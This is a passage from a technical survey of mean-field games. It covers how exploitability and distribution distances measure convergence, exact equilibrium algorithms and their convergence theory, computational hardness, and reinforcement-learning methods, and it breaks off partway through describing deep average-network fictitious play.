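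A better way to search is to train a deviator by reinforcement learning against the frozen population. *Approximate exploitability* (2020) applies this idea to large games in general and checks it against exact best responses in small ones. It also proposes a second measure, the amount of training the deviator needs, since one policy may be much harder to exploit than another with the same exploitability. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (2026) trains three deviators, one with the REINFORCE algorithm and two with other methods, and reports the largest gain. In its Battle game, the other two methods each found at least 94% of the gain that REINFORCE found. This agreement makes a large underestimate less likely, although all three deviators could still miss the same opportunity.

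Giving the deviator more information than the players have sets an upper limit on how much a player could gain by deviating. Wibault, Forkel and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrent Structural Policy Gradient for Partially Observable Mean Field Games*, study games with common noise in which agents see only a public signal, such as prices or the crowd's average position. They compare each policy with a deviator that has perfect information. They sample sequences of shocks and find the best response to each one separately, so the deviator in effect knows the shocks in advance.

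When the deviator has information that the players lack, the measured gain can stay well above zero even at equilibrium. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two places gives a reward of 1 and which gives 0, and crowding doesn't matter. Players who can't see the coin get an expected reward of 0.5 whatever they do, so every policy is an equilibrium. A deviator who knows the result gets 1, so the measured gain is 0.5. When crowding does matter, the value of the extra information depends on the mean field, so the measure can also rank two policies wrongly.

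### What a value near zero leaves open

Low exploitability is not evidence that a population is doing well, as the mean-field prisoner's dilemma shows. It also does not identify which equilibrium the population is near. Guo and Laurière ran an algorithm from 20 starting points near one of three known equilibria of their herd game. All 20 runs reduced exploitability to less than a thousandth of its initial value, but only 14 ended closest to the equilibrium they had started near. Magnino and colleagues found that solvers with similar exploitability reached different equilibria in a beach game with two bars.

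Policies with similar exploitability scores can behave differently in ways that matter for an application. In a macroeconomic game, Wibault and colleagues compared a method whose policies use past prices with one whose policies don't. Both reached similar exploitability, but only the agents that used past prices learned to spend their wealth as the game neared its end.

### Distances between distributions

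If the equilibrium is known, the distance between its mean field and the one an algorithm has reached is a natural alternative. The sum of absolute differences between the shares in each state is one option, but it doesn't depend on how far apart the states are. The Wasserstein distance does. It is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other,

W(μ, μ′) = min over g of Σ d(s, s′) g(s, s′),

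where d(s, s′) is the distance between two states, g(s, s′) is the share of the population shifted from s to s′, and the minimum covers every set of shifts that turns μ into μ′.

Suppose ten places lie in a row, one unit apart, and in equilibrium half the population is at place 1 and half at place 2. One algorithm moves the half at place 2 to place 3, and another moves it to place 10. The sum of absolute differences is 1 in both cases. The Wasserstein distance is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for the first algorithm and 0.5 × 8 = 4 for the second. In a finite-horizon game, Laurière and colleagues average this distance over all time steps, so the average can be small even if the error at one step is large.

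Low exploitability doesn't always mean that the population is close to the equilibrium distribution. If all rewards in the two-place game were a thousand times smaller, an even split would have an exploitability of only 0.0002, although a fifth of the population would still be in the wrong place. Exploitability can also be positive when the distribution is exactly the equilibrium one. Suppose that two places are equally good, that moving reduces an agent's reward by 0.1, and that in equilibrium half the agents stay at each place. If all agents instead swap places at every step, the distribution remains the same, but each agent could gain 0.1 per step by standing still.

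Most games have no known solution to compare with. Researchers can still measure how much the mean field changes between iterations, but Laurière and colleagues warn that this change can shrink to zero without the algorithm reaching equilibrium. Fictitious play, for example, averages all the mean fields found so far, so the thousandth one has a weight of 1/1000. It therefore changes the average by at most 0.002, measured as the sum of absolute differences, however poor the policy is.

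### Average reward and finite populations

Average reward is easier to obtain because it requires only running the policy. It is the right measure for mean-field control, but it can be misleading when the goal is to find an equilibrium. In the two-place game, average reward falls as the crowd moves from the social optimum to the equilibrium.

For applications, the most relevant measure is how much one player could gain by deviating in the actual finite population. Cui and Koeppl show in *Approximately Solving Mean Field Games via Entropy-Regularized Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) that, for any chosen margin, this gain exceeds the mean-field exploitability by at most that margin if the population is large enough. In a small population, the finite-size error can be larger than the exploitability. With ten players in the two-place game, a player can gain 0.012 by deviating from the exact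 mean-field equilibrium, so reducing exploitability from 0.001 to a millionth achieves little.

*Networked Communication for Mean-Field Games with Function Approximation and Empirical Mean-Field Estimation* (2024) directly estimates the gain from deviating in a finite population. It compares a deviating agent's best return over ten further rounds of learning with the other agents' mean return over the same rounds. If returns are noisy, taking the best of ten can overstate the gain.

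Such estimates are not very informative in coordination games. *Networked Communication for Decentralised Agents in Mean-Field Games* (2023) includes a game that rewards agents for gathering in one place, where a lone deviator gains little because its reward depends on whether the others gather. For example, if there are 100 places and each agent's reward is the share of agents at its own place, agents who scatter evenly earn 0.01 each and no deviator can earn more. Exploitability is therefore zero before the agents have learned anything, even though each would earn 1 if they all gathered. For this reason, both networked studies report a second measure of progress alongside exploitability.

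### Reporting results

A single run is weak evidence because the outcome can depend on the random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices. Wibault and colleagues use ten seeds and show 95% confidence intervals. They caution that results may differ between seeds because the runs reach different equilibria, so a wide interval does not necessarily mean poor convergence.

Reporting only a mean and standard deviation can also hide an outlier. Magnino and colleagues ran best-response iteration on ten randomly generated games of one type and report a mean final exploitability of 0.073, with a standard deviation of 0.219. Exploitability is never negative, so ten values can have a standard deviation three times their mean only if one value accounts for almost the whole total. The method must have come close to solving nine of the games and left an exploitability of about 0.7 in the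 tenth, which a list of all ten values would have made obvious.

Tuning should be reported just as openly. Magnino and colleagues try many settings for each algorithm, select the one with the lowest average final exploitability over four seeds, and publish the full results of the search. But they use the same four seeds for the main comparison, which favours algorithms with more settings to tune. Fictitious play has none in their tests, while particle swarm optimization, which moves a group of candidate policies towards the least exploitable ones found so far, has four. Rerunning the selected settings on fresh seeds would remove this advantage. Magnino and colleagues also recommend always including plain best-response iteration, since a game that it solves in a few steps does not test a more elaborate method.

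Iteration counts are a poor way to compare speed, because one algorithm's iteration may solve a whole decision problem while another's only evaluates a policy. Wibault and colleagues therefore plot exploitability against wall-clock training time. Guo and Laurière give each algorithm in their epidemic example a different number of iterations so that total running times are similar. Papers also have to state the hardware, because running time depends on it. In one of Magnino and colleagues' tests, a particle swarm with 800 candidates took 67 seconds on a conventional processor and less than 6 on a graphics card.

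A plot of the mean field and the policy shows which equilibrium an algorithm has found and whether the behaviour makes sense. It needs the exploitability beside it, because a crowd can look orderly on a plot without being in equilibrium.

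## How an equilibrium is computed when the model is known

A program that has the rules of a mean-field game can compute both halves of an equilibrium exactly. Backward induction finds a best response to any given mean field, and the forward equation finds the mean field that any given policy produces. Most algorithms alternate between the two until the policy and the mean field agree:

```
choose a policy π₀ and compute its mean field μ₀
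for k = 1, 2, …, K:
    policy step:      compute action values and choose πₖ from them
    mean-field step:  run the forward equation under πₖ and
                      update the mean field
```

The main variants fill in the two steps differently.

| Method | Policy step | Mean-field step |
|---|---|---|
| Best-response iteration | Best response to the latest mean field | Replace it with the new policy's mean field |
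| Damped iteration | Best response to a stored mean field | Move the stored mean field a fraction α of the way to the new one |
| Fictitious play | Best response to the average of all earlier mean fields | Include the new mean field in the average |
| Policy iteration | Best action in each state, if the old policy decides all later actions | Replace, as in best-response iteration |
| Online mirror descent | Softmax of the sum of all action values so far | Replace, as in best-response iteration |

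Magnino and colleagues also give pseudocode for mixed forms, such as policy iteration with an averaged mean field or with a softmax in place of the best action.

### The loop in the two-place game

In the two-place game, A is the better place whenever less than 70% of the population is there. If best-response iteration starts with nobody at A (m = 0), everyone's best response is to go to A, so the next mean field is m = 1. B is now better, so everyone goes there and m returns to 0. The iteration keeps alternating between 0 and 1 and never converges to the equilibrium at 0.7. In the three-step version of the game, the population alternates in the same way between staying at A and leaving it.

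Damping makes the jumps smaller. With α = 0.1, m rises to 0.1, 0.19, then 0.271, passes 0.7 in the twelfth round, and from then on fluctuates between 0.63 and 0.73. It doesn't settle, because each best response still sends everyone to the same place and α stays constant.

Fictitious play reduces the step over time. If the starting point m = 0 counts as the first mean field, the next averages are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4, 3/5, 2/3, 5/7 and 5/8. The average of k mean fields is always within 0.7/k of 0.7, and its exploitability soon falls to at most about 0.42/k. The average is the useful output because the best responses do not converge. They keep sending everyone to A or everyone to B, with exploitabilities of 0.6 and 1.4.

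In a game with several states, the averaged policy has to weight each earlier policy by the share of agents who were in the state when that policy was in use. Suppose that 90% of the population reaches a certain state under one policy and stays there, while 10% reaches it under a second policy and leaves. A plain average of the two policies would have agents stay with probability 0.5, but the weighted average gives 0.9. Perrin and colleagues note that this weighted policy reproduces the average mean field exactly when movement doesn't depend on the population.

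Policy iteration evaluates the current policy against its own mean field and then picks the action with the highest value in every state, so it doesn't have to solve for a best response. With a single agent, each round gives a policy at least as good as the last. This guarantee fails in a mean-field game because the new policy changes the mean field. At m = 0, going to A appears to be worth 1, but once everybody has gone there it is worth 0. In a one-step game, policy iteration is the same as best-response iteration, so it also jumps between m = 0 and m = 1.

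Online mirror descent also evaluates the current policy, but it keeps a running total Q̄ of the action values:

```
set Q̄ = 0 and choose a policy π
repeat:
    run the forward equation under π to get μ
    compute Q, the action values of π against μ
    add α × Q to Q̄
    set π(a | s) proportional to exp(Q̄(s, a) / τ)
```

The last line is the softmax, and the temperature τ controls how strongly the policy favours actions with a high total. If α/τ = 1 and the population starts evenly split, the share at A goes 0.50, 0.60, 0.65, 0.67, 0.68, 0.69, so the current policy converges without any averaging. If α/τ = 10, the steps are too large and the share goes 0.98, 0.16, 1.00. In this game, the limit on α/τ is about 4.8.

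Online mirror descent can reach an exact equilibrium even though it chooses actions through a softmax. If one action is always worse than another, the gap between their totals grows in every round and the probability of the worse action tends to zero. If two actions are equally good at equilibrium, the gap settles at the value that gives the equilibrium ratio of their probabilities.

### Equilibrium as an optimisation problem

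Exploitability is zero only at equilibrium, so an algorithm can also search for its minimum directly. The particle swarm method of Magnino and colleagues does this with a group of candidate policies. Each candidate is a list of numbers θ that a softmax turns into action probabilities. In every round it moves by a velocity v, which the algorithm updates as

v ← w v + c₁ r₁ (p − θ) + c₂ r₂ (g − θ).

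Here p is the least exploitable position that this candidate has visited, g is the least exploitable position that any candidate has visited, r₁ and r₂ are random numbers between 0 and 1, and w, c₁ and c₂ are fixed weights. The method requires no assumptions about the game, but it is not guaranteed to find an equilibrium. It also takes a lot of computation, because measuring the exploitability of 200 candidates means computing 200 best responses per round.

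MF-OMO, short for mean-field occupation measure optimisation, uses more of the game's structure. Guo and Laurière treat three things as unknowns: the mean field ν over states and actions, the value of being in each state, and a shortfall z(s, a) ≥ 0, which is how much an agent loses by taking action a instead of the best one. They then minimise a sum of three terms:

- the squared error in the forward equation;
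- the squared error in the equation that links values, rewards and shortfalls;
- Σ z(s, a) ν(s, a), the average loss from agents' use of inferior actions.

All three terms are zero at an equilibrium and only there. In the two-place game with an even split, A is the best place and is worth 0.5, so the shortfall is 0 at A and 0.4 at B. Half the agents are at B, so the third term is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, which is the exploitability.

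The sum is smooth when the rewards and movement probabilities are, so gradient descent can be used to minimize it, with a correction after each step that returns ν to the set of valid distributions. But the sum is generally not convex, so the descent can stop at a point that is not an equilibrium. The proof covers only runs that start close enough to an equilibrium. Someone who doesn't know where the equilibria are therefore has to try many starting points, which can lead to different equilibria.

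If rewards are linear in the mean field and movement doesn't depend on it, a program can find every equilibrium by guessing, for each state, action and step, whether no agent uses the action or its shortfall is zero. After each full set of guesses, the remaining equations and inequalities are linear. In the two-place game, guessing that nobody goes to A, or that nobody goes to B, is ruled out because it gives a negative shortfall, and guessing that agents use both gives m = 0.7. However, a game with 10 states, 3 actions and 20 steps has 2⁶⁰⁰ possible sets of guesses.

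### Why contraction requires regularisation

The oldest convergence argument concerns the map Γ that takes a mean field to the mean field of its best response. Γ is a contraction if there is a number κ below 1 such that, for any two mean fields,

distance(Γ(μ), Γ(μ′)) ≤ κ × distance(μ, μ′).

Banach's fixed-point theorem then implies that there is exactly one equilibrium and that best-response iteration converges to it. Each round multiplies the error by at most κ, so with κ = 0.5, ten rounds reduce the error at least a thousandfold.

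The usual way to prove a contraction is to show that the best response is unique and changes only a little when the mean field does. In a finite game this hardly ever happens. Magnino and colleagues prove that if the best response is always unique and changes continuously with the mean field, it doesn't change at all:

1. A unique best response must be deterministic. If it mixed two actions, both would be equally good, and always choosing either one would be another best response.
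2. A game with finitely many states and actions has only finitely many deterministic policies, and they are separate points with gaps between them.
3. Any mean field can change gradually into any other. A best response that varies continuously along the way cannot jump across a gap, so it must be the same policy throughout.

Cui and Koeppl proved a finite-horizon counterpart in 2021. In the two-place game, the best response jumps from A to B at m = 0.7, where it is also not unique. In finite games, the best response is unique and continuous only when agents never react to the crowd. Magnino and colleagues construct such a game with two places, a small penalty for congestion, and a penalty for switching so large that staying put is always best. Guo and Laurière's contraction theorem assumes a unique best response that is Lipschitz, and therefore continuous, so among finite games it covers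 only those of this kind.

Researchers get around the problem by changing the game. Entropy regularisation adds a bonus for randomness to the reward, equal to τ times −Σ π(a) log π(a) in each state. In a one-step game, the best response then becomes

π(a) = exp(r(a)/τ) / Σ_b exp(r(b)/τ),

which is unique and changes smoothly with the mean field. If τ is large enough, Γ is a contraction in the two-place game. But the equilibrium moves, because agents now give up some reward in order to be random.

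| τ | Share at A in the regularised equilibrium | Exploitability in the original game | Damping rates α with a guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.566 | 0.12 | all up to 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.666 | 0.023 | below 0.33 |
| 0.01 | 0.696 | 0.0025 | below 0.04 |

The last column comes from a condition that Guo and Laurière derive for congestion games of this kind. At τ = 1, even undamped iteration converges, but to an equilibrium with 57% of agents at A instead of 70%. A lower temperature reduces this bias but requires smaller steps. Yardim and colleagues point out that the contraction-based guarantees for stationary games all need heavy regularisation, and that some also require the population to settle quickly under every policy.

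Damping helps only when agents respond to a crowd by moving away from it. If agents prefer company, so that the reward is m at A and 1 − m at B, the even split is still an equilibrium. But for any τ below 0.5, a slight surplus at A leads to a larger surplus in the response, so the damped iteration moves away from the even split towards one of the crowded outcomes, however small α is.

### Monotone games

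Monotonicity is a more useful condition because it allows the best response to jump. Under the Lasry-Lions condition, when each difference in reward between two mean fields is multiplied by the matching difference in the crowd, the products add up to a negative number. A weak version also allows a sum of zero, so there may be several equilibria. Perrin and colleagues proved that even under the weak version, the exploitability of continuous-time fictitious play falls at least as fast as 1/t.

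A short calculation shows where this rate comes from. Let ν̄ be the average mean field at time t and β the mean field of a best response to it. ⟨r(ν̄), β⟩ stands for the total reward of an agent who follows the best response while the crowd is ν̄, that is, the sum of r(s, a, ν̄) β(s, a) over all states, actions and steps. The exploitability is then

φ = ⟨r(ν̄), β⟩ − ⟨r(ν̄), ν̄⟩ = ⟨r(ν̄), β − ν̄⟩.

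Continuous-time fictitious play moves the average towards the best response at the speed

dν̄/dt = (β − ν̄)/t.

This movement affects φ in two ways. At fixed rewards, the population earns more as it moves towards the best response, which changes φ by −⟨r(ν̄), β − ν̄⟩/t = −φ/t. The rewards also change as the crowd moves, which adds ⟨dr/dt, β − ν̄⟩. Since β − ν̄ is t times dν̄/dt, this term equals t⟨dr/dt, dν̄/dt⟩, and monotonicity says that it cannot be positive: rewards fall, on balance, where the crowd is growing. Changes in β itself have no first-order effect because β is already optimal. Altogether,

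dφ/dt ≤ −φ/t,

so t × φ never increases, and φ at time t is at most its value at time 1 divided by t.

The calculation works only if movement does not depend on the population. Otherwise a change in the population would also change where the deviating agent ends up, and the reward would no longer be a simple sum over a fixed β.

The theorem covers a continuous-time version of the algorithm, but people run a discrete one. In the two-place game, the continuous version starting from m = 0 at t = 1 reaches 0.7 at t = 3.3 and stays there, while the discrete version keeps overshooting. Perrin and colleagues conjecture that in general the discrete version's exploitability falls only as 1/√k after k rounds, so halving it would take four times as many rounds instead of twice as many. Proofs for online mirror descent under monotonicity also cover a continuous-time version, and Guo and Laurière note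 that the discrete algorithm needs a separate analysis with conditions on the step size.

### Potential games

In a potential game, all rewards come from a single function F of the mean field. The reward for taking an action in a state is the rate at which F rises as slightly more of the population takes that action in that state. If the transition probabilities don't depend on the mean field, an equilibrium is a point where the slope of F is zero or negative in the direction of every other policy.

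For the two-place game, F(m) = 1.4m − m². Its slope, 1.4 − 2m, is the difference between the rewards at A and B, and it peaks at m = 0.7. The average reward is a different function, which peaks at m = 0.6. In the version where agents prefer company, F(m) = m² − m, which has maxima at m = 0 and m = 1 and a minimum at m = 1/2. All three are equilibria, but a method that climbs F will normally reach m = 0 or m = 1, where all agents are in the same place.

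Geist and colleagues showed in 2022 that fictitious play in a potential game is the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, a standard optimisation method from 1956. In each round, Frank-Wolfe replaces the potential F with a linear approximation at the current point, finds the feasible point that maximises the approximation, and moves part of the way there. Finding that point is the same as computing a best response. When F is concave, the algorithm reaches an error of ε in at most order 1/ε² rounds.

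A potential exists only if the interactions are symmetric, meaning that a crowd at x affects the reward at y exactly as a crowd at y affects the reward at x, apart from effects that change every reward equally. Congestion at separate places satisfies this condition. Rock-paper-scissors does not, because paper gains from a crowd at rock while rock loses from a crowd at paper. Rock-paper-scissors is still weakly monotone, since the sum in the monotonicity condition is always zero.

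### Making the last policy converge

That zero causes trouble for methods that only follow the rewards. Suppose agents in rock-paper-scissors shift towards each option in proportion to its current reward. The shift is always at right angles to the direction to the equilibrium, so each step takes the population slightly further away. With a step size of 0.1, the distance grows by about 1.5% per step. Averaging the policies over the whole run can cancel the rotation, but the latest policy never settles. This is a problem when a neural network represents the policy, because averaging the weights of two networks does not average their policies.

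*Last Iterate Convergence in Monotone Mean Field Games* (Isobe, Abe and Ariu, 2024) gave the first proof that the latest policy itself converges under weak monotonicity. Its proximal-point method solves a sequence of regularised games. Each game penalises agents by λ times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far their policy departs from a reference policy. The equilibrium of each game becomes the reference policy for the next.

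In the two-place game with λ = 1 and an even split as the first reference, the successive equilibria are 0.566, 0.610, 0.639 and 0.658. The first is the same biased result as entropy regularisation at τ = 1. Moving the reference removes the bias gradually, without lowering the temperature.

The theorem does not give a convergence rate, and each step requires the exact equilibrium of a regularised game. Isobe and colleagues show that a form of mirror descent converges to this equilibrium exponentially fast. Their practical algorithm runs mirror descent for a limited number of steps before changing the reference policy. It converged in their experiments, but the theorem covers only the version with exact steps.

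Aydın, Başar and Saldi (2026), in *Monotone Inclusion Approach to Weakly Monotone Discrete-Time Finite-Horizon Mean-Field Games*, obtain an explicit rate without regularising the game. They list ten earlier results, and all those with an explicit rate relied on contraction or regularisation. Their method works on the state-action mean field ρ instead of the policy:

ρₖ₊₁ = Proj[ (1 − bₖ) ρₖ + bₖ ρ₀ + aₖ r(ρₖ) ].

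The term aₖ r(ρₖ) shifts agents towards actions with higher rewards. The term bₖ ρ₀ pulls the mean field back towards its starting point, which counteracts the outward spiral. This pull fades because bₖ shrinks like 1/k. Proj finds the nearest mean field that obeys the forward equation. If the game has several equilibria, the sequence converges to the one nearest ρ₀.

After T iterations, the remaining error in the equilibrium conditions is at most of order 1/√T, and an example with two crowd-averse destinations shows that this method can't do better in general. In a game of H steps, exploitability is at most √(2H) times this error. But the constants are large. For a game with 100 states, 3 actions, 15 steps and a reward sensitivity of 1, the smallest permitted setting gives a bound of about 82,000/√T, which takes nearly seven billion iterations to fall to 1. Each iteration also requires solving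 an optimisation problem with 4,500 unknowns. The theorem thus shows that the computation grows only polynomially with the size of the game, but the method may still be slow.

*Primal–Dual Kullback–Leibler Mirror-Prox for Dynamic Mean Field Games* (Bayraktar, Ekren and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for continuous-time games that uses neither regularisation nor best responses. The method keeps a state-action mean field and an estimate of the value of each state. Each update increases the share of agents using actions that look good under the estimated values, and corrects the values wherever the mean field violates the forward equation. Each round makes this update twice. The first is a trial step, and the method computes the rewards and errors at the point it reaches. The second starts again from the original point and uses those rewards and errors.

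The guarantee applies to the average over all rounds, which may slightly violate the forward equation. In finite-state games, Bayraktar and colleagues correct this by keeping the average's action probabilities and recomputing the population from its starting distribution. After K rounds, the corrected version has an exploitability of at most order 1/√K.

Both 2026 methods still require monotone rewards and movement that does not depend on the population, so their guarantees do not cover an epidemic or a crowd whose density slows people down.

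### How hard the general problem is

Yardim and colleagues show that without such structure, no algorithm is likely to be efficient on every game. Their results use the complexity class PPAD, which contains search problems that always have a solution, though there may be no quick way to find it. The defining problem is set in a vast network of separate paths. Given one end of a path, the task is to find another end, which must exist but may be exponentially many steps away. A problem in PPAD is PPAD-complete if a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem in the class. Computing a Nash equilibrium of a general two-player game is PPAD-complete, and most researchers believe no polynomial-time algorithm for it exists.

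A two-player game can be written as a mean-field game. Half the population starts in a room for player 1 and half in a room for player 2. Each agent picks one of its player's moves and walks to a place reserved for that move. At the next step, the agent earns what its move would earn on average against the moves of the other half. The distribution of moves in each half represents that player's mixed strategy, and any equilibrium of the mean-field game is a Nash equilibrium of the original game. Rewards are linear in the mean field and the rules of movement don't depend on it, so finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete even for finite-horizon games with these restrictions.

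Stationary games pose an additional difficulty when the population affects how agents move between states. Yardim and colleagues prove that, for some fixed level of accuracy, even finding a stationary distribution for a single fixed policy is PPAD-complete. The second half of the loop can therefore be intractable when the first half is easy.

The infinite population removes the number of agents from the calculation, but it doesn't make equilibria easy to find. The hardness grows with the number of states and actions. It concerns the worst case and depends on the belief that PPAD problems have no polynomial-time algorithms. Fast methods remain possible for monotone games, where the methods above have guarantees, and a method may still do well on particular games outside every known class. Small games may also be solvable by brute force. But it is very unlikely that any method is both fast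 and certain to work on every game with Lipschitz rewards and movement.

### Sets of policies and correlated equilibria

Mean-field PSRO (policy-space response oracles), which Muller and colleagues proposed in 2022, builds up a small library of policies. The algorithm computes an equilibrium in which agents may use only policies from the library, adds to the library a best response to the resulting population, and repeats. In the two-place game, if the library contains only "go to A", everyone goes there and the best response is "go to B". Once both are in the library, the restricted equilibrium is the 70/30 split and no new policy can improve on it. In larger games, solving the restricted game can be difficult because rewards usually depend nonlinearly on the mixture of policies.

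The restricted game also leads to a broader notion of equilibrium, in which a mediator coordinates the population. In a correlated equilibrium, the mediator draws a plan at random and privately recommends a policy to each agent, and no agent can gain by departing from its recommendation. For example, when agents prefer to be where the others are, the mediator can toss a coin and send everyone to A or everyone to B. An agent earns 1 by obeying and 0 by going to the other place. A coarse correlated equilibrium is a weaker condition, since agents have to decide whether to follow the mediator before they see the recommendation.

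## How reinforcement learning replaces the exact steps

Exact methods need known rules and few enough states to work through. When either condition fails, reinforcement learning can estimate from sampled experience what backward induction and the forward equation would compute. The algorithm still alternates between updating the policy and the mean field, but each update now introduces its own error.

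### Two meanings of learning

Laurière and colleagues explain in their survey that game theorists and computer scientists use the word "learning" differently. In game theory, players learn by adapting to or imitating one another over time, and theorists study whether this leads to an equilibrium, and to which one. In machine learning, a program learns if its performance at a task improves with data. Most research on learning in mean-field games is of the second kind. A program uses samples to solve for an equilibrium, and the steps it takes need not resemble anything a real crowd would do.

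In a finite-horizon game, each iteration of fictitious play revises the policy for every time step. Iterations therefore don't correspond to time in the game, and a falling exploitability curve shows the computation converging rather than a population adapting. The distinction is less clear in some methods for stationary games, which make one update per step of the game, so the population moves while the policy changes. Agents that each learn from their own experience are closer to what game theorists mean by learning.

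### A best response by trial and error

To learn a best response, a single representative agent interacts with a simulator that stores the mean field. The agent chooses an action, and the simulator uses the mean field to compute the reward and the next state. The agent doesn't need to observe the crowd. As long as the mean field is frozen, it is a fixed part of the agent's environment, so standard reinforcement learning algorithms work without modification.

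The simplest is Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated action values. After each step it makes the update

Qₜ(s, a) ← Qₜ(s, a) + α [ r + max over a′ of Qₜ₊₁(s′, a′) − Qₜ(s, a) ],

where r is the observed reward, s′ the observed next state and α the learning rate. Backward induction would average over all possible next states, while Q-learning uses the one that occurred and relies on many visits to average out the luck.

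In the three-step version of the two-place game, with the population evenly split, staying at A at step 1 is worth 1.0, as calculated earlier by backward induction. If the agent already knows the value of the last step and starts with an estimate of 0, successive visits with α = 0.5 raise the estimate to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875. The agent also has to try actions that look bad, since it would otherwise never correct an estimate that is too low. It usually does this by choosing a random action with a small probability ε.

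A table is impractical when there are many states. A deep Q-network (DQN) replaces it with a neural network that takes the time step and the state as inputs. Training reduces the squared difference between the two sides of the Q-learning equation on a random sample of stored transitions. A second, slowly updated copy of the network estimates the value of the next state, because if the main network did this, every update would shift the target it is being trained to match.

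When actions are continuous, finding the maximum over a′ is hard. Actor-critic methods avoid this step by training one network to choose actions and another to estimate their value. Two popular versions are PPO, which limits how far an update can change the policy, and SAC, which rewards some randomness in the policy.

Fictitious play has to repeat this training in every iteration against a different mean field. Online mirror descent only has to evaluate the current policy, so it replaces the maximum in the update with an average over the policy's actions.

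### Where the simulator gets the mean field

A model-free agent learns without being given the transition probabilities, but the simulator it trains in may use them. In OpenSpiel, a widely used library of games, the simulator computes the mean field exactly from the transition probabilities, while the agent learns from samples. This is useful for testing a reinforcement learning algorithm because it removes one source of error. But anyone who can build such a simulator for a small game could also compute the best response directly.

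Outside such tests, the learning algorithm also has to estimate the mean field. *Mean Field Reinforcement Learning* (Carmona and Laurière, 2026), a monograph on the social-optimum side of the subject, therefore treats learning with a mean-field simulator and learning with a finite-population simulator as separate problems.

With finitely many states, the obvious way to estimate the population distribution is to count the simulated agents in each state, with the usual sampling error of order 1/√N. In continuous space, counting is not enough for games whose rewards depend on the density at the agent's exact position, because no two simulated agents stand at the same point. A common solution is to replace each agent with a small bell curve and add up the curves, but this changes the game. If the true density is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.05 and the smoothing curve is equally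 wide, the estimated density at the centre, where the crowd is thickest, is 5.6 instead of 8.0. A penalty proportional to density is then 29% too low there.

Magnino, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Continuous Mean Field Games*, train a density model instead. Their algorithm, DEDA-FP, uses a conditional normalizing flow, a neural network that transforms a simple random number z into a position x = f(z, t), where t is the time step. The transformation is invertible, so in one dimension the density at x is

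p(x | t) = p₀(z) × |dz/dx|, with z = f⁻¹(x, t),

where p₀ is the density of z. For example, if z has a standard normal distribution and f(z) = 0.5 + 0.1z, then x = 0.7 corresponds to z = 2. The density of z there is 0.054, and the transformation squeezes the line by a factor of ten, so the density of x is 0.54.

Training adjusts f so that the positions of simulated agents become as probable as possible. The trained model can produce new positions and give the density at any point, whereas some earlier generative models could only produce positions. In a game where agents spread out through four rooms, DEDA-FP generated 5,000 trajectories more than ten times faster than two simpler versions without the density model. Its final exploitability was about the same as theirs, so in that test the density model improved speed and the description of the crowd more than it improved the policy.

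### One program, two learning rates

A program can also learn the action values and the mean field at the same time, from the experience of a single agent. Angiuli, Fouque and Laurière (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games, with Applications to Economics*, keep a table Q and an estimate ν of the state-action distribution for every time step. Whenever the agent takes action a in state s, the program updates both:

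ν ← ν + ρ_ν [ δ(s, a) − ν ],

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + ρ_Q [ target − Q(s, a) ].

Here δ(s, a) is a distribution with all its weight on the pair just observed, and the target is the usual Q-learning target, with the reward computed from ν. The agent's own history thus replaces the simulated crowd.

If ρ_Q is much larger than ρ_ν, the action values settle while the crowd hardly moves. The agent learns a best response to a nearly fixed mean field, which then drifts towards the behaviour this response produces. When both settle, they form an equilibrium. If ρ_ν is much larger, the estimated crowd follows each change in the agent's policy almost at once. The agent then evaluates its policy as if everyone had adopted it. This is the planner's problem, so the same program finds the social optimum.

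Both rates fall over time. After k episodes of a game with N steps, with v visits to the pair in question at that time step, they are

ρ_ν = 1 / (1 + k)^(ω_ν) and ρ_Q = 1 / (1 + N v)^(ω_Q).

Angiuli and colleagues choose the exponents by experiment. In one of their two problems, people divide their wealth between consumption and investment, and investment becomes less productive as average investment rises. In the other, traders sell shares while their combined trading moves the price.

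| Problem | Target | ω_Q | ω_ν |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment and trading | Equilibrium | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| Investment | Social optimum | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| Trading | Social optimum | 0.65 | 0.15 |

In the investment problem (N = 2), suppose a state-action pair has been visited 1,000 times after 10,000 episodes. With the equilibrium exponents, ρ_Q is about 0.015 and ρ_ν about 0.0004, so the values change almost 40 times faster than the crowd. With the social-optimum exponents, ρ_Q is about 0.005 and ρ_ν about 0.63.

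The mean-field prisoner's dilemma illustrates the difference. If c is the share of cooperators, cooperating gives a reward of 4c − 1 and defecting gives 4c. But in this program, the agent's own action changes the estimate of c before the program computes the reward. Cooperating raises the estimate to (1 − ρ_ν)c + ρ_ν, and defecting lowers it to (1 − ρ_ν)c. Cooperating therefore appears to earn 4ρ_ν − 1 more than defecting, which is positive when ρ_ν is above 1/4. With an exponent of 0.85, ρ_ν falls below 1/4 after four episodes, and the agent learns to defect, as in equilibrium. With an exponent of 0.05, it stays above 1/4 for about a trillion episodes, and the agent learns to cooperate.

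With an exponent of 0.15, the advantage would disappear after about 10,000 episodes, so in this game the length of the run matters as well as the ratio of the rates. The theory behind the social-optimum version avoids the problem by redefining the value of action a in state s to assume that everyone else in state s takes action a too.

Angiuli and colleagues compared the learned policies with known or separately computed solutions, averaging over ten runs. The program approximated both solutions in both problems, but in the trading problem its accuracy declined towards the final time. The researchers regard the choice of rates as the main remaining difficulty. The program is also limited because it ends up with one preferred action per state. In the two-place game, its estimated mean field could settle near the 70/30 split, but its final policy would still send everyone to the same place.

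### Averaging policies that are neural networks

Fictitious play needs the average of all past best responses, which is easy to compute when policies are tables. When policies are neural networks, averaging their weights does not work. For example, a network with two hidden units can output its input x unchanged by computing max(0, x) − max(0, −x). A second network with the same units in the opposite order computes the same function, but each of its weights has the opposite sign. Averaging the two gives a network whose weights are all zero, so it outputs 0 for every x.

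One way around this is to keep every network. Each agent draws one at random at the start of the game and follows it to the end. But memory use grows with every iteration, and the result is a collection of policies instead of a single equilibrium policy.

Laurière, Perrin and colleagues (2022), in *Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Mean Field Games*, proposed two remedies that later work still builds on. The first, deep average-network fictitious play, trains one network to imitate all the past best responses. Each iteration has four steps:

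1. Generate the mean field of the current average policy.
2. Train a best response to it, for instance with DQN.
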